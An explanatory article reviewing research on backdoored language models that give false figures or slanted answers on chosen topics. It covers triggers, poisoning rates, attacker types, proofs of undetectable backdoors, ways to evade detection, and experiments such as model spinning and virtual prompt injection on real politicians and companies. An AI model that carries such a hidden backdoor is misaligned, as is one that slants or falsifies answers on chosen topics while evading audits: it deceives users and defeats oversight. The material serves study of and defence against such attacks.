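# Misinformation and manipulated sentiment from backdoored language models

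## What a backdoored language model is and who can plant one

A backdoored language model is a text-generating AI system that answers normally until its input meets a condition someone chose in advance, and then gives the answer that person wanted. Research on the problem began with image recognition. In 2017, researchers trained a classifier to mislabel any picture with a small added patch, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). In a chatbot, the planted answer can be a false figure, an invented event, or a slanted account of a politician, a company or a law.

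Suppose an assistant reports official statistics correctly for every country except the fictional Norland. When a user asks for Norland's unemployment rate, which is published as 9%, the assistant says 6%, in the same tone as its correct answers and with the same mention of the national statistics office. Questions about Norland's economy are the *trigger*, the condition in the input that switches the behaviour on. The lowered figure is the *payload*, what the model does once triggered. Together they form a *backdoor*, behaviour that someone trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the trigger is present.

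In *data poisoning*, the attacker adds or alters training examples, and the *poisoning rate* is the share of examples that are bad. Five hundred false answers about Norland among 50,000 training examples give a poisoning rate of 1%. Suppose the finished assistant answers a million questions about national statistics, 5,000 of them about Norland. If it gives the false figure in 4,500 of those, the *attack success rate* is 90%. The *false activation rate* is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the payload. At 1%, 9,950 people asking about other countries would also get a rate cut by a third. That is about twice as many people as the attacker was targeting, and somebody would soon notice, so an attacker with a narrow target needs a false activation rate well below 1%. *Clean performance* is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger, and the attacker wants it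 to match that of an unaltered model.

Some of these numbers are harder to measure than they look. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define the attack success rate as the mean of the scores, from 0 to 1, that a scoring function gives to answers to triggered inputs. A false unemployment figure is easy to score, but scoring a hostile tone takes judgment. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, had ChatGPT label each answer positive, neutral or negative, so their rates depend on ChatGPT's labels as well as on the model being tested.

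The false activation rate depends just as heavily on which clean inputs the researchers pick. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in speech models so that one person's natural voice triggered the payload. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the payload appeared on 77% of that person's recordings. It also appeared on 0.3% of clips from a collection used in training and 26% of clips from a collection new to the model, with wide variation between training runs. In the transcription model Whisper-medium, the payload never appeared on either collection, but the word error rate on the new one rose from 6.7% to 13.2%.

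Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) formally define a backdoored model in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. Let Bd(x) equal 1 when an input x contains the trigger and 0 when it does not. A backdoored model returns the correct output y when Bd(x) = 0 and the attacker's output y* when Bd(x) = 1. The model therefore performs two tasks that conflict on every triggered input. They argue that natural triggers must appear in only a small fraction of inputs, or the model could not stay accurate at its main task. For example, an assistant that falsified every country's figures would fail its accuracy tests.

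### The stages at which someone can alter a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them in stages.

In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, much of it scraped from the web. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). No one can read that much, and attackers can tamper with its sources. For example, the publisher of a training set may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and replace the pages' content.

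*Instruction tuning* turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it on requests paired with good answers. These datasets are far smaller than those used to train the original text predictor. Alpaca, the model Yan and colleagues attacked, was tuned on 52,000 pairs, so 520 bad pairs are enough for a poisoning rate of 1%.

In *preference training*, people judge which of two answers is better, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks in which poisoning a small fraction of these comparisons corrupted the reward model and, through it, the assistant.

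Someone who has a model's weights can also plant a backdoor without using training data, by finding the weights that affect a particular word or fact and editing them directly. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reports that this usually doesn't require retraining the whole model, and describes one method that changed only the numbers representing a single trigger word.

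### Word triggers and topic triggers

A *word trigger* consists of particular words or characters. Early ones were meaningless strings of letters that almost never occur in ordinary writing. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) explains that a common word would set off the backdoor by accident in daily use. Attackers can also require several trigger words at once, which sharply reduces accidental activation, according to *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors.

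A rare trigger is harder to deliver, though. If ordinary users never type the string, the attacker has to get it into the input, either by typing it or by hiding it in a document that the model will read. This is easy for someone trying to get their own message past an automated filter, but it is a serious obstacle for a propagandist, because the people they want to mislead are the ones typing the input.

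A *topic trigger* is the subject of the input, such as a particular politician, however the user words the question. Users set it off unknowingly by asking about that subject, so the attacker needs no access to the conversation. Fendley and colleagues call this an "identity trigger", meaning that the attacker leaves the input unchanged. Topic triggers matter most for misinformation because the false answer reaches people who are curious about the subject, at the moment they ask, for as long as the model stays in service. Yan and colleagues add that well-meaning users far outnumber people who set out to misuse a chatbot.

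The two kinds of trigger can overlap. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of a film-review classifier that rates every review containing the name of the director Ed Wood as positive, whoever wrote it. A name is a string of characters, so this is a word trigger, but reviewers type it without any help from the attacker. A company name, drug name or stock-market symbol would work the same way. A name is still a less precise trigger than a topic, because it misses questions that describe the subject without naming it and fires when the name is mentioned only in passing.

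The literature has no settled names for the types of trigger. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, call word triggers "syntactic" and topic triggers "semantic". Zhou and colleagues use "syntax-level" for triggers that are sentence structures, and *Lethe* classifies attacks with topic triggers as "triggerless".

Some authors would not call a topic-triggered attack a backdoor. NIST, whose classification draws on the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022), uses "backdoor poisoning" only for attacks with a trigger pattern and "targeted poisoning" for attacks that change a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs. Yan and colleagues concede in a footnote that their attack is strictly targeted poisoning and that they use "backdoor" loosely. The distinction is unclear even in NIST's text, whose examples of targeted poisoning include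 a language model that mishandles queries containing a particular trigger word or phrase. The label matters little here, since a topic is a chosen condition like any other.

### Who can plant a backdoor

An attacker who supplies training data has the least control. Yan and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The attacker can publish a dataset and promote it until a developer adopts it, or work as a contractor whom developers pay to write and label examples. Either way, the attacker controls only the examples it supplies, not the training, the finished service or what users type. It also has to keep the poisoned share small to avoid alerting the developer. Das and colleagues say that earlier work mostly studied poisoning rates of 5% or lower for this reason.

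A distributor of altered models has much more control. Many organisations build on models that someone else trained, often downloading them from a sharing platform such as Hugging Face, and know little about where a model came from or what went into it. A distributor can take a capable open model, retrain it or edit its weights, check that the payload appears when it should, and upload the result. A distributor can also offer add-on weights, which are small files that adapt a large model to a particular job. Liu and colleagues single these out as dangerous because users download them from public repositories without realising that they may carry a backdoor. The distributor loses control once the model is downloaded. The recipient may then train it further, and also writes its instructions and chooses which documents to give it.

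An attacker can also plant a backdoor through training code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that a few altered lines in a shared software library can generate poisoned examples during someone else's training run. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data or the finished model.

The developer controls the data, the training method and the weights, as well as the instructions and the logs if it also runs the service. It doesn't need to hide poisoned examples from anyone, so the poisoning rate can be as high as 100%. Das and colleagues build their study around this adversary, reasoning that a model's builder may want to shift public sentiment for ideological reasons. But the attacker they specify fine-tunes an existing model and shares it through a platform, so their findings apply at least as much to a small distributor as to a company with a popular chatbot.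 Krčo and colleagues also list a malicious insider as a possible attacker, and an employee with access to the training pipeline might act without the employer's knowledge.

### Other causes of false or slanted output

A wrong figure for Norland would not by itself be evidence of a backdoor, because several other faults produce the same output and need different remedies.

The most common cause of a false figure is hallucination, in which the model has no reliable memory of the figure and generates a plausible one, without anyone having intended the error. Hallucinations would normally affect many poorly documented countries, with errors in both directions, whereas the planted error affects only one country and always makes it look better. Telling them apart takes many questions about many countries.

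Prompt injection works through text that the model reads while in use. NIST distinguishes direct injection, in which the user types instructions that override the operator's, from indirect injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. Neither changes the model's weights, and the effect ends when the text is removed. A backdoor, by contrast, persists across conversations and doesn't need hostile text in any of them.

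*Retrieval contamination* is false output caused by pages that a system looks up when it answers. A page can cause it just by containing a wrong number, even if it contains no instructions. If the assistant found Norland's 6% on a doctored website, removing that page from its sources would fix the error, but retraining the model would not. NIST treats the poisoning of a system's document collection as a form of indirect prompt injection, while Liu and colleagues include it in their survey of backdoor threats even when the model itself has not been tampered with.

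Hidden operator instructions can imitate a backdoor most closely. Most chatbots work under a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before the conversation and users do not normally see. A line in it about Norland's unemployment rate would produce the false 6% without any training. Yan and colleagues explain why a dishonest developer might still prefer a backdoor. Users sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, and anyone who reviews the logs can read it, whereas a model's weights contain no written instruction to leak.

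Unlike a backdoor, a general political slant has no trigger to switch it on and off. Every model picks up some attitudes from its training data. In 2023, Yan and colleagues asked the unaltered Alpaca 7B open-ended questions, and 0% of its answers about Joe Biden were negative, compared with 6% about OpenAI and 10% about abortion. *Sentiment steering*, a payload that makes answers on one subject more favourable or more hostile, has to be measured as a change from such a baseline. A general slant can also be deliberate. In 2024 work reviewed by Fendley and colleagues, Chen and colleagues trained a model on a few hundred politically slanted answers and found that the slant spread beyond the subjects of those examples. This is data poisoning, but without a trigger it is not a backdoor.

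*AI Integrity* (2026) also describes a "secret loyalty", in which a model would work towards an attacker's goals in many situations without needing a specific trigger. It rates the sophisticated form as the most severe long-term threat but judges that current models lack the abilities for it. Researchers have already built simpler versions in the lab. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports on models trained to favour one principal, meaning the person or body whose interests they serve, to test whether auditors could detect the loyalty.

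## Why a biased or false answer can pass as normal: the formal arguments

Under Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's definition of a backdoor, every triggered answer is a mistake, so anyone who knows the correct answer can catch it. A year later they pointed out that many language model tasks have no single correct answer. On those tasks, an attacker can get the output they want from a model that is doing its job properly.

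### Slant, fact and the set of acceptable answers

Two careful people will summarise the same news article differently, and an editor might accept either version. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes a model that summarises articles normally unless they mention a chosen name. If an article does, the summary is still acceptable but also flatters the person named. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this *model spinning*.

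To cover spinning, they define the attacker's aim more generally. Let Y be the set of all texts the model could produce. The aim is a predicate, t_meta: Y → {0, 1}, a test that every output either passes (1) or fails (0). In an ordinary backdoor the test is trivial, because only the attacker's chosen output passes it. A spinning attacker needs a test like "this summary is favourable", which requires a second model to classify sentiment. A model has a *meta-backdoor* if it does its main task well on every input and its outputs also pass t_meta whenever the trigger is present.

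The attacker can meet both demands for an input x only if A(x), the set of acceptable outputs for x, contains at least one output that passes t_meta.

Suppose an article on Norland's economy contains three facts: inflation fell from 8% to 5%, unemployment stayed at 9%, and the government borrowed more than it had planned. An accurate summary could say "Norland has cut inflation by three points in a year" or "Norland's government has overshot its borrowing plans, and 9% of workers still have no job." The first would please the government and the second would please its opponents, but a reader who checked them against the article would find no factual error in either. "Norland has cut inflation to 3%" contradicts the article, so it isn't in A(x).

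If a question has one correct answer, A(x) has one member and the argument fails. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge this, giving classification and part-of-speech tagging as tasks where spinning is impossible. Making a chatbot give a false inflation rate is therefore a conventional backdoor attack, however fluent the chatbot is. The false rate goes unnoticed only until someone checks it against the record, while a slanted summary can still pass as normal after such a check.

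Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) note in *Spinning Language Models* that some texts are so negative that no coherent summary of them could be positive. Given such a text, a model spun to be positive must produce either a summary that isn't positive, which defeats the attacker's aim, or one that is incoherent, which is no use to the reader.

The argument's weak point is the word "acceptable". Researchers usually score summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, and translations with BLEU, which works similarly. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that neither measures truth. One of their test articles was about a lion that had escaped from a South African park. The unaltered model's summary scored 47.6 on the single-word version of ROUGE, while a triggered summary about "a lazy lion" scored 56.2. It scored higher despite the insult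 because the rest of the sentence happened to match the human version better.

An invented fact can get through in the same way. In the earlier paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov print a triggered summary from BART, a summarisation model, in which Michelin buys a tyre-fitting business for £1.5bn, a price that isn't in the source article. The trigger may not have caused the error, since without it the same model gave a figure of about 1,000 people evacuated from a flooded German town, which wasn't in its source article either. Either way, a good score doesn't show that a summary is true, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't claim that it does. They say that propaganda has to be plausible in context but need not be true.

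### Random tests and average scores

False figures and slanted summaries can escape notice if the trigger is rare. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to build a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but such random checks will miss bad behaviour on inputs that rarely occur.

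A tester who draws n ordinary queries at random will miss the trigger every time with probability (1 − q)^n, where q is the share of ordinary queries that meet the trigger. This is because each query misses it with probability 1 − q. If one query in 1,000 is about Norland's economy, there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 test queries will include none on that subject.

A test that includes the trigger can still fail to expose the backdoor, because the payload may not appear or the tester may not notice it. Assume, for illustration, that the attack succeeds 44.5% of the time and the tester notices a slanted answer 20% of the time. With a 0.001 chance of including the trigger, one random test exposes the backdoor with probability 0.001 × 0.445 × 0.2 = 0.000089, and 1,000 tests expose it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000089)^1,000, or about 8.5%. The tester would need about 33,700 tests for a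 95% chance of exposing it.

Slanted and false answers differ in the third factor, the chance that the tester catches a bad answer. If the payload is a false figure and the tester has the official statistics, the tester can catch every wrong answer automatically, so this factor rises from 0.2 to 1. The same 1,000 tests then catch a backdoored answer about 36% of the time, but the tester has found only one wrong number, which could be a hallucination.

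These calculations assume that the tests are independent and that testers ask about the same things as users. A test set written to measure coding and mathematics might contain no questions about Norland, in which case no number of tests drawn from it would help.

Average benchmark scores are even less sensitive. Suppose a benchmark has N questions, each scored from 0 to 1, and a share q of them meet the trigger condition. If the backdoor leaves all other answers unchanged, only qN scores can change, each by at most 1, so the average moves by at most q. With 10,000 questions and q = 0.001, at most ten right answers become wrong, and a score of 80.0% falls to 79.9%, which is too small a drop to prompt an investigation. If the backdoor also activates by mistake on a share f of the other questions, the average could move by up to (1 − q)f more, and careless training could also lower performance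 on questions without the trigger. Slanted answers may not lower the score at all, as the lion summary shows.

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Cryptography gives much stronger results for one kind of trigger, a secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains the model and produces the key, and the second uses the key to flip the model's decision on any input by changing that input slightly. In the loan example, the dishonest firm could sell applicants advice on which digits of their application to alter.

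In the formal definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. *Black-box* undetectability assumes that the investigator can only send inputs and read outputs, while the stronger *white-box* undetectability assumes that the investigator has the full description of the model, including its weights.

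Their black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, a hidden routine determines the output. Without the private key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Much of cryptography rests on the same assumption.

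The white-box results are narrower, covering two simple types of network with a single hidden layer whose weights are chosen at random. The attacker trains the network normally on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, involving lattices in one case and finding sparse patterns in noisy data in the other. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether popular training methods allow the same attack.

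Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend the white-box result to larger networks and then to language models. A prompt has no last decimal place to hide a key in, so they assume that a binary code can be hidden in ordinary text. For example, they suggest using typing errors, where a misspelt word stands for 1 and a correct one for 0.

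The backdoored model contains an honest model and a malicious one. It feeds the hidden code into a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short string into a longer one that looks random. If the result matches a string stored in the backdoored model, the malicious model produces the answer.

Suppose the stored string were replaced with a truly random one. No efficient algorithm could detect the swap. But the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all the longer strings, so almost certainly no code would ever match, and the model would behave exactly like the honest one. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* then scrambles the programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart two that have the same size and behaviour. This is why nobody could find the backdoor. Once scrambled, the backdoored model looks like the scrambled honest model, even to someone who has all the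 weights.

This proof compares the backdoored model with an honest model that its developer has also scrambled, so it gives no guarantee for a model released without scrambling. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical" and do not build the method for hiding codes in text. They also leave open whether someone who has seen a few triggered prompts for a language model could work out how to make more.

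Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only supply training examples cannot get this kind of protection. If a model learns the trigger rule from the labels on poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and recover the rule. Poisoning also cannot install a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, because the model has to learn the rule during training.

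Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2), using two secret rules about lists of numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position in the list. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule mixed all the positions using secret weights. Neither the backdoored models nor the defender's did better than chance on new lists under this rule, although the backdoored models memorised much of their training data.

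The result holds only if the defender already has representative examples of triggered inputs, and someone who doesn't suspect Norland has none. Kaneko also says that recovering a trigger rule is a separate problem from noticing that a model has a backdoor. So a data supplier can't rely on cryptography, but the backdoor may still go unnoticed if nobody asks the right question.

### Reach against secrecy

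The cryptographic proofs are of little use to a propagandist. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that the inputs that activate an undetectable backdoor "must have vanishing density" in the data, so ordinary users will practically never produce one. This works for a loan applicant who has bought the key to the backdoor, but a propagandist needs a trigger that ordinary people will activate, which means testers can activate it too.

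The table below uses the same assumed rates as before, 44.5% for the payload appearing and 20% for a reader noticing it.

| Share of queries that meet the trigger | Payload answers per million queries | Chance that 1,000 random tests expose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 45 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 445 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 4,450 | 59% |
| 1 in 10 | 44,500 | over 99.9% |

Users add to the risk of detection. At one query in 1,000, a service that answers a million queries a day would give 445 slanted answers daily. If users were as observant as the assumed tester, 89 of them would notice something wrong each day. The real number could be much lower, since a user sees one answer, has no reason to be suspicious and usually has nothing to compare it with.

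A tester who suspects the right subject has a much easier job, because every question meets the trigger condition. Each question then has an 8.9% chance of exposing the payload, so 33 questions give a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. The tester can also compare answers as a group, which weakens the argument from many acceptable answers. If comparable politicians get one hostile answer in 20 and this one gets nine in 20, the difference needs explaining, even if each answer is defensible on its own and every sentence is true.

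It is hard to know which subject to suspect. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's proposed detection method inserts candidate names into test articles and looks for names that cause unusually large changes in the output. It runs the whole test set for each candidate, so the computation required limits how many names a tester can check. With 1,000 equally plausible subjects and 33 questions on each, a tester would need 33,000 questions, hardly fewer than random testing would take. Testing by subject saves questions when there is good reason to think that some subjects, such as candidates in a close election, are likelier targets than others.

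An attacker can respond by narrowing the trigger, for instance to questions about Norland's unemployment asked in one regional language. The attacker then misses most of the audience, but this matters little if the aim is only to reach voters in that region. Kaneko found that combining conditions also makes the task harder for a defender who starts without examples. When a backdoor required one or two particular strings to appear together, examples found by an automated search of the model worked as well as examples labelled with the attacker's own rule. When it required ten, most attempts to recover the rule from 10,000 such examples failed. However, Kaneko's attacker also needed more training examples as the number of strings rose.

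The other possible response is a milder payload. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered an attacker who tries to evade their detector by training the BART summariser to keep its triggered outputs close to its normal ones. The most cautious setting they tried left little to detect, but it also removed the slant: 40.8% of summaries were positive with the trigger, against 40.9% without it.

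## Experiments that change how a model speaks about a person, company or issue

A flattering summary can also be an acceptable one, but an attacker still has to train a model to produce it whenever the trigger appears. Researchers have done this with summarisers, translators and chatbots since 2021. The size of the effect varies widely, partly because some attacks work better than others and partly because the models were already friendlier to some subjects.

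### Model spinning

One way to build a summariser that flatters a politician is to train it on articles about that politician, each paired with a flattering summary. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that there may be few articles about a new politician, and that somebody has to write the summaries. In 2021 they did not think the attacker could have a machine write them, because such a machine is what the attacker is trying to build.

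They solved this by training the summariser using a second model, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be positive. The summariser processes an article containing the trigger, the classifier scores the summary, and training adjusts the summariser's weights to raise the score. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

For this to work, the score has to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights. A summariser calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary and then picks one. A tiny change in the weights shifts the probabilities slightly but usually leaves the chosen word the same, so the score doesn't move and can't be used to work out which way to adjust the weights.

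Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore skip the choice of word and give the classifier a blend of all the candidates, which they call a pseudo-word. The classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. If the summariser gives "praised" a probability of 0.6 and "criticised" a probability of 0.4, the classifier receives 0.6 times the vector for "praised" plus 0.4 times the vector for "criticised". If the probability of "praised" rises to 0.61, the blend moves slightly towards "praised" and the score rises slightly. In general, the classifier receives p × W, where p is the row of probabilities and W is the table of the classifier's word vectors.

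Rewarding only positive scores would ruin the summariser, so the training also rewards good summaries, with or without the trigger, and penalises positive slant when the trigger is absent. In one set of runs, the researchers removed that penalty and stopped rewarding good summaries of triggered articles. The classifier then rated more than 99% of triggered summaries positive, but those summaries shared almost no words with the human-written ones.

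The main test used BART-base, a summariser with 140 million parameters, on BBC news articles. The trigger was the word "Bolshevik", which replaced a name in each test article. The table gives the main result and several variations. In the last column, higher is better for the overlap scores ROUGE and BLEU, and lower is better for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text.

| Model and task | Attacker's aim | Original model's outputs meeting the aim | Spun model's outputs meeting the aim, with trigger | Quality, original to spun |
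|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, BBC summaries | positive | 41.2% | 65.3% | ROUGE-1 41.7 to 40.2 |
| BART, BBC summaries | toxic | 31.3% | 48.9% | ROUGE-1 41.7 to 40.3 |
| BART, BBC summaries | implies "success" | 14.6% | 43.4% | ROUGE-1 41.7 to 38.8 |
| BART, summaries from 38 news publishers | positive | 48.9% | 51.3% | ROUGE-1 38.6 to 35.0 |
| GPT-2, continuing a news story | positive | 48.3% | 94.4% | perplexity 26.3 to 29.4 |
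| Marian, German to English | negative | 31.2% | 53.6% | BLEU 39.4 to 32.1 |
| Marian, Russian to English | negative | 34.5% | 48.1% | BLEU 29.7 to 25.2 |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report an overall gain of 20–30% on the attacker's aim, but individual results range from 2.5 percentage points on the collection from 38 publishers to 57.5 points in another GPT-2 test. Quality fell slightly for most summaries and more for translations. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the short texts in the translation tests, where changing one word can alter the meaning of the whole.

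The attacks with the highest success rates don't necessarily produce the most convincing propaganda. One triggered GPT-2 passage, about a lion, uses the word "fantastic" three times in four sentences. The same classifier was used to train the model and to grade it, and that classifier was trained on Yelp reviews of businesses, where "fantastic" usually indicates a positive review. A model trained this way can learn to score well without writing anything a newspaper reader would find persuasive.

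The training also changed how some models wrote when the trigger was absent. The spun BART model wrote positive summaries of untriggered BBC articles 40.3% of the time, close to the original's 41.2%. But the share of positive untriggered outputs fell from 48.3% to 34.8% for GPT-2, and from 83.6% to 44.3% for a BART model that summarised patents. The penalty on positive slant seems to have overcorrected in these two models, and anyone comparing them with the originals could see the difference.

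Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then tried 15 other triggers on the BBC summaries, including company names, public figures and invented people. Eight of them raised the share of positive summaries by 22 to 30 percentage points, and the other seven by only 8 to 11. How common the name was doesn't explain the split, since "Twitter" and "Mozilla" were both in the stronger group and "United Nations" and "Studebaker" were both in the weaker one. The triggers with larger gains also tended to reduce summary quality more. Chance in the training runs may have mattered more than the names. An attacker can't switch to a more effective name if the goal is to flatter a particular person, such as David Attenborough, whose name produced the smallest gain (41.2% to 49.6%).

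A model's developer may never use the attacker's model directly, so they also tested whether the slant would transfer to a new model. There were three routes:

- When the developer trained a clean BART model on data that included the spun model's summaries, the share of positive triggered summaries rose by 12.5 points.
- When the developer started from a spun pre-trained model and taught it to summarise, the share rose by 6.4 points.
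- When the developer took a finished spun summariser and trained it further on clean articles, 3.6 points of the slant remained.

The first route had the largest effect, but it used 79,960 slanted summaries alongside 204,045 normal ones. That is a poisoning rate of 28%, far more than an outside supplier could expect to add unnoticed.

### Virtual prompt injection

By 2023 an attacker could get a language model to write slanted answers by asking for them. Yan and colleagues used this ability in their attack, virtual prompt injection. The attacker chooses a topic and writes an instruction in plain language, such as a request to be subtly negative about that topic. The backdoored model then responds as if every user who raised the topic had added the instruction to their question.

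Formally, let X_t be the set of all inputs on the chosen topic, let p be the hidden instruction, and let x ⊕ p be the input x with p attached. The backdoored model M should behave as follows:

- M(x) = the response to x ⊕ p, if x is in X_t
- M(x) = the response to x, otherwise

If the topic is Norland's government and the hidden instruction is to be critical, a user who asks what Norland has done about inflation gets the answer that a model without the backdoor would give if the user had also asked it to be critical.

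To teach the model this rule, Yan and colleagues had a stronger model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, answer questions on the topic with the instruction attached. They then deleted the instruction and kept each question with its slanted answer. The rule therefore never appears in the training data, and the model has to learn it from the examples. Unlike model spinning, this attack doesn't require control over the training procedure.

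The researchers planted the backdoor in Alpaca 7B at a poisoning rate of 1% and asked the model 200 new open-ended questions on each topic. The table shows the share of answers that ChatGPT labelled negative. For comparison, it also shows results for the unaltered Alpaca and text-davinci-003 when they openly attached the instruction to each question.

| Topic | Unaltered Alpaca | Unaltered Alpaca, told openly to be negative | Backdoored Alpaca | text-davinci-003, told openly to be negative |
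|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% | 34% |

On Biden and OpenAI, the backdoored Alpaca followed its hidden instruction much better than the unaltered Alpaca followed an explicit one. On all three topics, it did nearly as well as the stronger model that wrote the slanted answers it was trained on.

Two control experiments help to explain why the attack worked. Training Alpaca on the same questions with normal answers left its rate of negative answers about Biden at 0.5%, so extra training on the topic was not enough to produce the slant. The poisoned examples also have to be about the target, since a rival method called AutoPoison, which attached the hidden instruction to randomly chosen questions, reached only 10.5%.

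Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to steer because the model had already been trained on so much text about it, whereas OpenAI was relatively new. Three topics are too few to test this, and the last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation. Even when openly told to be negative, text-davinci-003 gave negative answers about abortion only 34% of the time. If the answers it generated to train Alpaca were equally mild, Alpaca had few negative examples to learn from.

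The test questions also limit how high these rates can go. Some asked for a plain fact, such as which president Biden served under as vice president, and others asked for his achievements. These would be hard to answer negatively without answering badly, so 44.5% understates how often the slant appeared on questions that could reasonably be answered negatively.

With only 52 poisoned examples (a poisoning rate of 0.1%), 40% of the answers about Biden were negative, compared with 44.5% when much more of the data was poisoned. The test used 200 questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points, and the difference could be due to chance.

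GPT-4 also graded answers for quality on a scale of 1 to 10. On 218 general instructions, the average went from 5.1 to 5.0 for the model with the Biden backdoor. On questions that met the trigger condition, the average fell from 7.3 to 5.3 for Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. Openly telling text-davinci-003 to be negative about Biden lowered its grade by a similar amount, from 7.8 to 5.7. Yan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 gave the answers lower grades because they were biased. A slant that barely changes a word-overlap score can therefore lower a grade based on content by two points.

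To check that the slant stayed on its target, the researchers asked 200 questions on each of several contrast topics, which called for the same kinds of answers about different subjects, and reported little effect. A companion experiment showed that a topic trigger can be as narrow as one programming language. The model was trained to add a harmless extra line when asked for Python code, and the line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3% of answers to questions about Java, another programming language.

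The attack worked about as well on the 13-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. Yan and colleagues also attacked a commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a private copy on their own data. The attacked model gave negative answers about Biden 29% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

### When the developer is the attacker

In February 2026, Das and colleagues published more than 1,000 evaluations of what a developer could achieve by backdooring its own model. Most used Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta released in 2023. The researchers tried poisoning rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%. They reused Yan and colleagues' questions about Biden, OpenAI and abortion, so both studies cover the same three subjects, all tied to American public debate.

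Of the five attacks compared, two used word triggers, with results averaged over a dozen ordinary words such as "truck" and "honestly". The Composite Backdoor Attack needs several trigger words at once, while EmbedX alters the numbers that represent the trigger words inside the model. The other three attacks used topic triggers. One was virtual prompt injection, which used answers from GPT-4. The other two trained Llama 2 on slanted answers it had written itself. One taught it to imitate those answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the other taught it to prefer them to its normal answers (direct preference optimisation).

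Their score is the average negativity of the answers, which another model, GPT-5-nano, rated from 0 to 10, divided by 10. A score of 0.5 can mean that every answer was rated 5, or that half were rated 10 and half were rated 0. The scores therefore can't be compared directly with the 44.5% and 72% from the earlier study, which are shares of answers.

The unaltered Llama 2 scored 0.13 on all three topics. The table gives the average for each attack when the aim was to make answers more negative. In the last column, the training answers contained the normal reply followed by the hostile one, which Das and colleagues thought might make the backdoor harder to remove.

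| Attack | Trigger | Mean negativity, hostile answer alone | Mean negativity, normal answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.13 | not applicable |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | words | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| EmbedX | words | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Virtual prompt injection | topic | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | topic | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Direct preference optimisation | topic | 0.29 | 0.26 |

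Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers generally work better than word triggers for making a model negative. The averages support this, but most of the advantage comes from virtual prompt injection, the only attack that used GPT-4's answers. They suggest that this attack succeeded because its training answers were better. When Llama 2 learned by imitating its own slanted answers, a topic trigger did no better than the word triggers. So the quality of the slanted text may matter more than the type of trigger.

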